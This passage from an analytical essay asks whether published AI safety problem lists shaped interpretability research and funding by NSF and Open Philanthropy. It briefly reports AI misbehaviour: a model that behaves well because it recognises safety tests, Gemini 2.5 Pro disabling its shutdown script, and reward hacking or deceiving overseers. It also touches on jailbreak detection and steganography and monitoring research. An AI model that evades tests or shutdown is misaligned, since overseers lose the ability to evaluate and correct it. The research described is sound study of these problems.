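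Petrov's result shows why the condition about ties matters. The more technical a question is, the more likely its author was already working on the answer. This list has more such people than the other three because it has 42 authors, many of whom lead or advise research groups.

Anwar and colleagues do not seem to have published any assessment of what became of the questions in their list. They predicted in it that some research directions would become outdated and that new developments would reveal challenges they had missed, but they did not propose a way to track progress. Anwar now describes his recent focus as chain-of-thought monitorability, or whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. His papers since the list include one on steganography in language models, co-written with Christian Schroeder de Witt, another of the list's authors. Both topics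 are close to problems in the list, but Anwar's choices are not evidence of whether it persuaded other people.

Two and a half years is also a short time to judge questions this large. A student who read the list in 2024 and started a doctorate that autumn may not finish until 2028 or later. Students may publish parts of their work sooner, but they often explain how they came to their subject in a dissertation and rarely do so in a conference paper. The best evidence on whether the list reached the junior researchers it was written for may therefore not exist yet.

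## Did the 2025 interpretability list change the direction of interpretability research?

Interpretability research changed direction in 2025. Some leading researchers lost confidence in the field's most popular method, and one prominent team gave up the goal of fully explaining neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published that January, describes many of the weaknesses that led to both changes. But researchers had found most of those weaknesses before the list was published, and some of the people who changed course had helped write it.

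Interpretability was already the largest safety subject at leading conferences, so any influence the list had should be easier to see in work on its specific problems. Four of these are useful tests: splitting networks into parts, checking explanations, building benchmarks, and putting the research to practical use.

### How sparse autoencoders work

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so describing neurons one at a time explains little. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known form of sparse dictionary learning, are small networks trained to separate these concepts.

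An autoencoder reads the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers *x*, and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

Each number in *f* is the strength of one candidate concept, or latent, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The second equation tries to rebuild *x* from the latents. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

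The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second pushes most latents towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers hope that each latent will then match one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning the most popular family of methods for splitting networks into parts without labelled data, then described eight weaknesses. One was that its reconstructions of a network's activity are inaccurate. In one experiment, replacing activity in the small language model GPT-2 with an autoencoder's reconstruction cut performance by 10% if the autoencoder was trained on data for the task, and by 40% if it was trained on general text. A larger and sparser dictionary reduces the error, but in the extreme case it has one latent for every piece of data, which explains nothing.

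Another weakness was that sparse latents aren't always easy to interpret. For example, a latent that seems to detect words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a separate latent for "short" activates instead. For most of the eight weaknesses, Sharkey and colleagues cited research from 2024 or earlier.

### New ways to split up a network

Sharkey and colleagues also pointed out that autoencoders describe the activity passing through a network, not the parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) that produce it. Days before the list appeared, Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and two others had posted a method for splitting up the parameters directly. Bushnaq, Sharkey and Dan Braun published an improved version that June. As with Petrov's result on the 2024 list, the people who described the open problem were already working on it.

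A second suggestion was to train networks that are easier to take apart, such as by removing most of their connections. This idea was old too, and the list cites a 1988 paper on it. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which most connections were zero, and found simple circuits inside them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 defence of trying to understand networks fully, uses that work as part of its case. The remaining obstacle is the cost of training, which Sharkey and colleagues had also worried about. Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw no sign that such training would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

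Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, were probably the most prominent new use of dictionary methods. The researchers replaced part of a language model with a more interpretable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a particular prompt. They found that the model represented possible rhymes for a couplet before starting the second line. They said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

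Two months would have been far too short to build such a system, and the list already discusses the 2024 methods that the system grew from. Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson worked on both the graphs and the list, so a citation between the two would be weak evidence of influence.

### Checking explanations and comparing methods

Sharkey and colleagues complained that interpretability researchers often treated hypotheses as conclusions. This concern was already well established. By 2018, researchers had shown that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced much the same result whatever the model had learned.

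*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026) applied a similar check to sparse autoencoders. A common way to score an autoencoder is to have a language model describe each latent, then test how well the descriptions predict when the latents are active. In many settings, autoencoders trained on networks with random parameters scored about as well as those trained on real language models. Since a random network has learned nothing, a high score can't show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

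A first version of the paper appeared under a different title in January 2025, the same month as the list. The conference date, more than a year later, therefore doesn't show that the list prompted the work.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is more likely to have been influenced by the list, since none of its authors co-wrote the list and they had a year to read it. They created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what a perfect autoencoder would find. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Autoencoders may do better or worse on real language models, but the result suggests that the method can fail even when its basic assumption is true.

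Sharkey and colleagues recommended testing on known answers, among other checks. However, Sharkey had already tested autoencoders on artificial data in 2022, and Korznikov and colleagues gave a different reason for their study, which was a growing number of negative results on practical tasks.

Work on benchmarks also began before the list. Researchers had already built networks from simple programs so that the correct explanation was known, and in December 2024 a group released SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark came out after the list, in April 2025. Its two parts test whether a method can find the connections a model relies on for a task and whether it can find where the model stores a particular quantity, such as the answer to an intermediate step.

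On the second part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained with labelled examples did best. Sharkey and colleagues had wanted this kind of comparison, but it appeared less than three months after their list. Atticus Geiger and David Bau co-wrote both papers.

### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Sharkey and colleagues argued that researchers should compare interpretability methods with the best alternatives on real tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, even when users had disguised them with a jailbreak.

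The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which takes a learned weighted sum of the model's internal activity and flags a prompt if the total is high enough. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 to test the probes on unfamiliar data. The test prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

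The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap between the single-latent probe and the ordinary one.

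Smith and colleagues also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's whole reconstruction instead of a few latents, and it still did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activity. The autoencoder seemed to be discarding information about harmful intent, so choosing better latents would not have been enough to fix the failure.

The autoencoders did reveal flaws in the data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which slightly favoured the ordinary probe because it might have learned to rely on them. The researchers thought they could probably have found the flaws without autoencoders, given more time.

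The team decided to do less research on improving sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool. It based this decision on its own work and several outside studies. One of the outside studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested probes in difficult conditions. Autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

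The list already cites a 2024 version of that study, though for the favourable result that one latent was a more accurate guide to the grammar of sentences than a dataset's official labels. It also cites another study behind DeepMind's decision, by Farrell and colleagues in 2024, which found that editing latents was not a competitive way to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The list and the decision therefore drew on some of the same evidence.

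Smith and colleagues cite the list only in passing, to direct readers to its catalogue of autoencoder faults. Their experiment would have been the same without the list. Two of the eight researchers, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, had also co-written the list.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment was a poor test of autoencoders, because even if an autoencoder found every concept perfectly, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Another commenter on the results added that a linear probe is designed to find a concept that people have already labelled, whereas autoencoders are appealing because they might reveal the model's own concepts. An accurate autoencoder could therefore fail the test if the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the human one.

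Marks preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the latents. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had removed gender-related latents from a system that guessed people's professions from short biographies. They needed no data labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task.

Nanda replied that no single experiment had changed his mind. He said that several practical uses had failed, faults in the method kept appearing, and the few successes seemed niche. Together, these seem like reasonable grounds for spending less effort on autoencoders, although the probing experiment alone would not have been.

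### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, announcing that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now preferred to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable version of it in current models, and try the simplest methods first.

In one example from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in some existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers weakened that recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did not produce a better one.

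In another example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and concluded, without needing to look inside the network, that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The DeepMind team gave several reasons for its change of direction. Its progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Newer models showed worrying behaviour that older ones had not, so there was more to study. The newer models also reasoned at length and used tools, which many existing techniques could not handle. The team also thought that AI able to match people at most tasks might arrive within two to five years, so it valued work that would be useful soon.

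All of these would have been reasons to change course even without the list, which the post does not name. The day after it appeared, Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by describing case studies that had influenced him. He had also changed his mind well before December. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July, he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully.

The post thanks nine people for making some of its arguments earlier. Two of them, Jack Lindsey and Stephen Casper, co-wrote the 2025 list, and a third, Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote the 2016 and 2021 lists. Six of the people who wrote the 2025 list commented on drafts. Some of the list's ideas may have reached DeepMind through these people, but they could have passed on the same ideas even if nobody had written the list.

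The change also matches only part of what Sharkey and colleagues recommended. They wanted fair comparisons with other methods and more attention to practical use, and DeepMind adopted both. But Sharkey and colleagues also wanted better theories of how to divide a network into parts, and thought progress would be fastest if scientific and practical work continued side by side. DeepMind still considered reverse-engineering worth some people's time, but wanted more researchers to move to practical problems.

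About two weeks after the post, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda and included Sharkey among the people associated with it. The label was so new that it must have described work already under way. DeepMind also did not abandon the older tools. That same month, it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of autoencoders and transcoders for other researchers to use.

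### Nanda's 200 smaller problems

Nanda's earlier list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, was very different. It was a series of posts, begun in December 2022, that opened with a guide to getting started and then grouped small projects by topic. For example, a newcomer might train a tiny network to sort a short list of numbers and work out how the network does it. Nanda also gave a talk for beginners, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he described as partly an advertisement for the series.

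Another reader made *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could scan the problems and choose one. The reader also invited them to record what they were working on, to avoid duplication and find collaborators. Of these lists, this one has come closest to having a register like those used for medical trials, because a dated entry could show that someone chose a problem from the list before starting work on it.

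Nobody seems to have published a count of how many problems people claimed or finished. Without one, the spreadsheet can't show whether small tasks attract more work than broad ones. Even a count could misstate how much work was done, because a newcomer may claim a problem and give up, or finish it and never update the entry.

Small tasks are at least easier to check. Two people could probably agree on whether someone had explained a sorting network, but they might argue for years about whether the field had found the right definition of a feature. A newcomer can also do a weekend project, whereas most problems on the 2025 list could occupy a research group.

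On the other hand, specific tasks can go out of date quickly. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. The list did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which he now considered one of the more interesting areas. It covered superposition, the important problem that autoencoders are meant to overcome, but not the method itself, which would dominate the next two years. Less than a year after he wrote that note, his own team decided that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders.

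### An agenda or a record of shared doubts?

The 2025 list seems to have recorded doubts about interpretability methods that its writers and many of their colleagues already had. There is less support for the view that researchers began testing those methods more rigorously because the list recommended it.

Sharkey and colleagues said in their announcement that the list had authors from 18 organisations. A document that combines views from so many groups in a small field tends to contain what they already believe. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that, after so much work on dictionary learning, there was "broad agreement" that splitting up a network was still a central problem. If that was true in January 2025, much of the criticism that followed would probably have appeared without the list.

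The list's less familiar requests are a better test of whether it set an agenda. Sharkey and colleagues wanted the field to agree on a few networks to study closely, as biologists study fruit flies. They wanted each network to be cheap to use and have public training data, with several copies trained from different random starting points. They said GPT-2 met some of these criteria.

There is little sign that the field has agreed on such networks. DeepMind instead warned in its post that results from tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small may not apply to the most capable systems, a risk Sharkey and colleagues had also acknowledged. But if researchers had been following the list, more of them would probably have taken up a proposal that depends on coordination.

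The list may still have made existing doubts easier to act on. A student who wanted to criticise sparse autoencoders in early 2025 could cite a paper by many of the field's best-known researchers, which might have helped persuade a sceptical supervisor or reviewer. Smith and colleagues also relied on it, referring readers to its catalogue of the method's faults instead of writing their own. Such support could have sped up some projects, but the researchers behind the most visible changes of 2025 hardly needed it.

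## Did the lists work through funders and through their own authors?

A problem list can affect research even if the researchers never cite it. A funder might pay for work on the list's problems, or one of its authors might hire people to work on them. The 2021 list probably influenced the wording of a large American funding call, but most of the people it funded came from older fields. In the other calls examined here, the lists' authors seem to have mattered more than the lists.

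### A government call with familiar wording

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of US federal support for basic research at universities, invited proposals on the safety of systems that use machine learning. It planned to award $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme.

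The opening of NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) closely resembles the abstract of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that machine learning systems were "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and "increasingly deployed in high-stakes settings". NSF wrote of AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings". Each remark is common, but it would be a surprising coincidence for all three to appear in both texts in the same order and in almost the same words.

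NSF did not cite the list. It did not cite any other research paper in the call either, so the missing citation tells us little. The contents overlap only in part:

| Problem in the 2021 list | NSF's call |
|---|---|
| Robustness to rare events | Wanted |
| Robustness to deliberate attack | Excluded |
| Detecting anomalies | Wanted, including after a system is in use |
| Understanding a model's internal workings | Wanted where testing from outside would miss unexpected behaviour |
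| Calibration | Unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data is an example of a failure to prevent |
| Proxy gaming | Competent pursuit of an unintended objective is another example |
| Learning human values | Not mentioned |
| Defending computer networks, helping institutions decide | Not mentioned |

The clearest difference is that NSF excluded deliberate attacks. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) included both extreme hazards and adversarial threats under robustness. NSF kept only the hazards, perhaps because it already funded cybersecurity research through a separate programme.

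NSF also refused to fund projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy. A year later, Hendrycks and several colleagues studied the same concern in *Safetywashing*, which tested whether safety benchmarks measured only general ability.

It is unclear who drafted the call, because NSF named four programme officers as contacts but no authors. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the call, says that it followed "a year of negotiation" and that Open Philanthropy's support was essential. The talks therefore began around early 2022, a few months after the list came out. The familiar sentence could have come from an NSF official who had read the list, from Open Philanthropy's staff, or from one of the list's authors.

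Other people were also trying to interest NSF in AI safety at the time. In *Action* (2022), posted that January, Evan Murphy asked readers to help persuade NSF to choose AI safety for a different programme, the Convergence Accelerator. The list was therefore at most one of several influences on NSF, and the offer of outside money was probably more important.

### Who won the money

NSF announced the first awards later, giving $10.9 million to 11 projects. It described each in only a sentence or two, so sorting them by listed problem is a matter of judgement:

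| Closest listed problem | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events or distributional shift | 3 | Testing self-driving software on rare but realistic scenarios |
| Anomaly detection and monitoring | 2 | Recognising data that differ from what a system normally sees |
| Safe exploration | 3 | Weighing the risk of an action against what the system could learn from it |
| No close match | 3 | Assessing the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain environments |

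Five of the 11 projects fit under the robustness or monitoring headings of the 2021 list. Another three are closest to safe exploration, which is a separate problem in the 2016 list but not in the 2021 one. None is mainly about honesty, proxy gaming or human values, and only two are about generative AI.

These matches are weak evidence that the list steered anyone, because the call's rules favoured engineers who design controllers for aircraft and robots. Every proposal had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how the researchers would check it. Projects costing more than $800,000 also had to include experiments on a real system that used machine learning. These engineers were used to working this way.

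They also won the grants. In February 2025 Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a workshop for the programme's grant holders and other safety researchers. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the grant holders had their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery) or formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system will behave. This fits Myers's finding, from his work on medical grants, that scientists mostly answer calls close to what they already do.

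The money may still have changed some of their work. Someone who had spent years proving ordinary flight software safe might have moved on to neural networks because of the grant. To find out, one would have to compare the winners' earlier papers with their proposals and ideally, as Myers did, also look at the later work of applicants who narrowly missed out.

The workshop participants' ideas of safety also differed from those in the lists. One of their definitions of safety was staying within a set of allowed states, such as the positions in which a small drone does not hit the ceiling. An engineer can then try to prove that the drone will never leave that set. This works only if someone can write down everything that counts as unsafe, and Amodei and colleagues had listed side effects as a problem because designers often can't.

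The workshop did bring the programme closer to the lists' subjects. Alur invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing, and one of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the call. That group wanted more research on tampering with the training data of robots and AI agents, on groups of interacting models, and on using interpretability to defend against attacks. Each of these subjects, or a closely related one, appears in at least one of the four lists.

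None of the workshop report's 16 references is a list, but at least three are papers co-written by people who had also written one. Nicholas Carlini helped write a paper on stealing part of a commercial language model, Hendrycks helped create the HarmBench test, and Stephen Casper worked on a method for making models resist harmful requests. The workshop participants were using these results, which they could have done without having seen a list.

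### Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy has had a more direct connection with the lists' authors. In October 2021, a month after the 2021 list came out, it offered grants of up to $1 million for projects of up to two years in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. All four are close to problems in the 2021 list or the 2016 one, though the main text of the call for proposals does not seem to cite either.

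The 2021 list can't have determined these directions, because Open Philanthropy had asked for comments on a draft of them before the list came out, and said then that it was unlikely to add or remove any. The people involved better explain the overlap. Steinhardt, who had co-written both lists, wrote *Measuring and forecasting risks*, the description of that direction, with input from Beth Barnes. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* credits Owain Evans, who had given feedback on the 2021 list, on the direction for truthful and honest AI. So some of the same people were proposing similar problems in a paper and in a funding call at about the same time. If research on honesty grew afterwards, it would be very hard to say whether the paper or the funding call had caused it.

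Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Different versions of its announcement give totals from $14.5 million to $16.6 million, apparently because it added recipients. The version with the highest total names six recipients for interpretability and two for measuring and forecasting risks. Steinhardt had written in *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI* that the area could absorb $10 million or more in high-quality projects. Two recipients is a modest response for a direction that a well-known researcher had designed and promoted, although the number of recipients does not show how much money each direction got.

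David Bau, one of the interpretability recipients, later co-wrote the 2025 list. Apollo Research compiled that list on behalf of another funder, Schmidt Sciences. So funders also had some influence on the lists.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was planning to spend much more. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to award roughly $40 million over five months, in grants typically of $50,000 to $5 million. The request described 21 research areas. It cited "Amodei et al", presumably the 2016 list, only once and in passing, together with two other works, for the claim that a capable system could get round training on human feedback by reward hacking or deceiving the people overseeing it.

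The longer guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025), names none of the four lists. The areas include a newer form of reward hacking, but not side effects or safe exploration. Applicants working on reward hacking had to study cases where human raters make mistakes that a model could exploit. Open Philanthropy was not interested in projects that only showed that a trained reward model could be exploited. The 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used a model in place of human raters, would probably not have qualified.

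The areas on interpretability are much closer to a list. Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, better benchmarks, and comparisons with methods that do not look inside the model, all of which Sharkey and colleagues had recommended that January. But applications closed in mid-April, so Open Philanthropy's staff were probably writing the call at about the time the list appeared. They credited the idea of splitting up a network's parameters directly to an argument by Chughtai and Bushnaq, who had co-written the list but made that argument in a separate piece of work.

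Funders can make a list's recommendations compulsory. Sharkey and colleagues could only suggest that researchers compare their methods with the best alternatives, but Open Philanthropy made such comparisons a condition of funding for work on practical uses of interpretability. If a list's advice got into rules like these, it could affect people who had never heard of the list. In this case, however, complaints about weak comparisons were common enough that Open Philanthropy could have come up with the rule without the list.

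Open Philanthropy said that the areas it had chosen were biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew, and that it had consulted technical advisers. On an older page about its fellowships, it had warned that its reading lists contained too many papers by people its staff had talked to. Talking to its staff might therefore have been a better way for a researcher to influence its priorities than publishing a list.

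This money can also explain only a limited amount of the research. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text from the three large machine learning conferences, 120 (about 5%) credit Open Philanthropy, and ten credit the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder. These figures miss papers that did not acknowledge their funding, but most safety papers at those conferences probably did not depend on either funder.

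Governments have also begun to write lists. In 2026 NSF and the defence research agency DARPA announced AI Forge, a programme based on a report on critical AI challenges for national security. They plan to revisit the challenges every six months. If they publish each version, readers will be able to see when a problem entered or left the list and compare those dates with changes in research.

### What the 2016 authors did next

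Of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Steinhardt has the clearest connection to later lists. He and Dawn Song advised Hendrycks during his doctorate at Berkeley, and Steinhardt then co-wrote the 2021 list with him. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 to run Steinhardt's laboratory, which studies how to align machine learning systems. Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, whose competitions used the 2021 list's headings.

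Paul Christiano worked on human feedback and scalable oversight at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in 2021. Researchers there later studied how to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to find by sampling. For example, a model might behave well in a million tests and then do something disastrous in an unusual situation after release. This problem is related to distributional shift. In 2025 Open Philanthropy made the problem one of its favoured areas and referred applicants to the Center's research and Christiano's account of it.

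Christiano also moved into government. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) lists him as a senior adviser who contributed before taking up a role at the US AI Safety Institute. Its writing group included Casper and Florian Tramèr, who had both co-written the 2024 list, and Deborah Raji, who had criticised the 2016 one. Governments consult people who write problem lists, but they may choose them for their research rather than their lists.

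Dario Amodei and Chris Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's work on reward hacking and scalable oversight continues two of the five problems from 2016. Olah's main subject, interpretability, was not one of the five, and in 2015 he was already publishing on how to see what image-recognition networks had learned. John Schulman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, six months before the list appeared.

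### Would they have done the same without a list?

But these people may have written a list because they already cared about its problems. Christiano seems to have had his project on human feedback in mind before June 2016. Olah built his career largely on a subject outside the five problems. Schulman was already at the company where he later worked on reward models. All three could easily have had much the same careers if nobody had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

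A list could still help its own authors. Someone who wants to start a safety team has to persuade managers to pay for it and researchers to join it. A paper that describes definite problems and has well-known authors may make both easier. If two extra people joined Amodei's team because they had read the list, their work would count as steering even though he would have worked on safety anyway.

Steinhardt made a similar argument in *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, where he explained his call for grants. He wrote that few people want to build harmful AI, but that the size and shape of the risks were unclear, and that defining and measuring them "makes it much easier to mobilize resources to reduce them". This is first-hand evidence of how one list author thought about attracting money and people. But he was arguing for future research on measurement, and did not say that the 2016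 list had brought in any resources.

The NSF call is the best example of how this might work. An official justifying a new programme needs a short account of why it matters, and the 2021 list, by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, offered one. But an outside funder was also offering to pay part of the cost. The money probably did more than the paper to get the programme approved, with the paper mainly helping to describe it.

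Better evidence would have to come from inside these organisations. NSF's early drafts could show when the familiar sentence first appeared and who added it. A company's budget requests could show whether managers cited a list when asking for more staff. New recruits could say what they had read before they applied, although someone who joined a team to work with Amodei might well have read his paper for that reason.

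The objection is weakest for people who were still students when a list came out. Hendrycks was a student when he cited the 2016 list in a paper that October. He had probably begun the paper before the list came out, so the list may not have drawn him into the field. It could still have affected what he did next, and his choices affected many other researchers through the Center for AI Safety. But he also worked closely with Steinhardt for years, and an adviser usually influences a student far more than a paper does.
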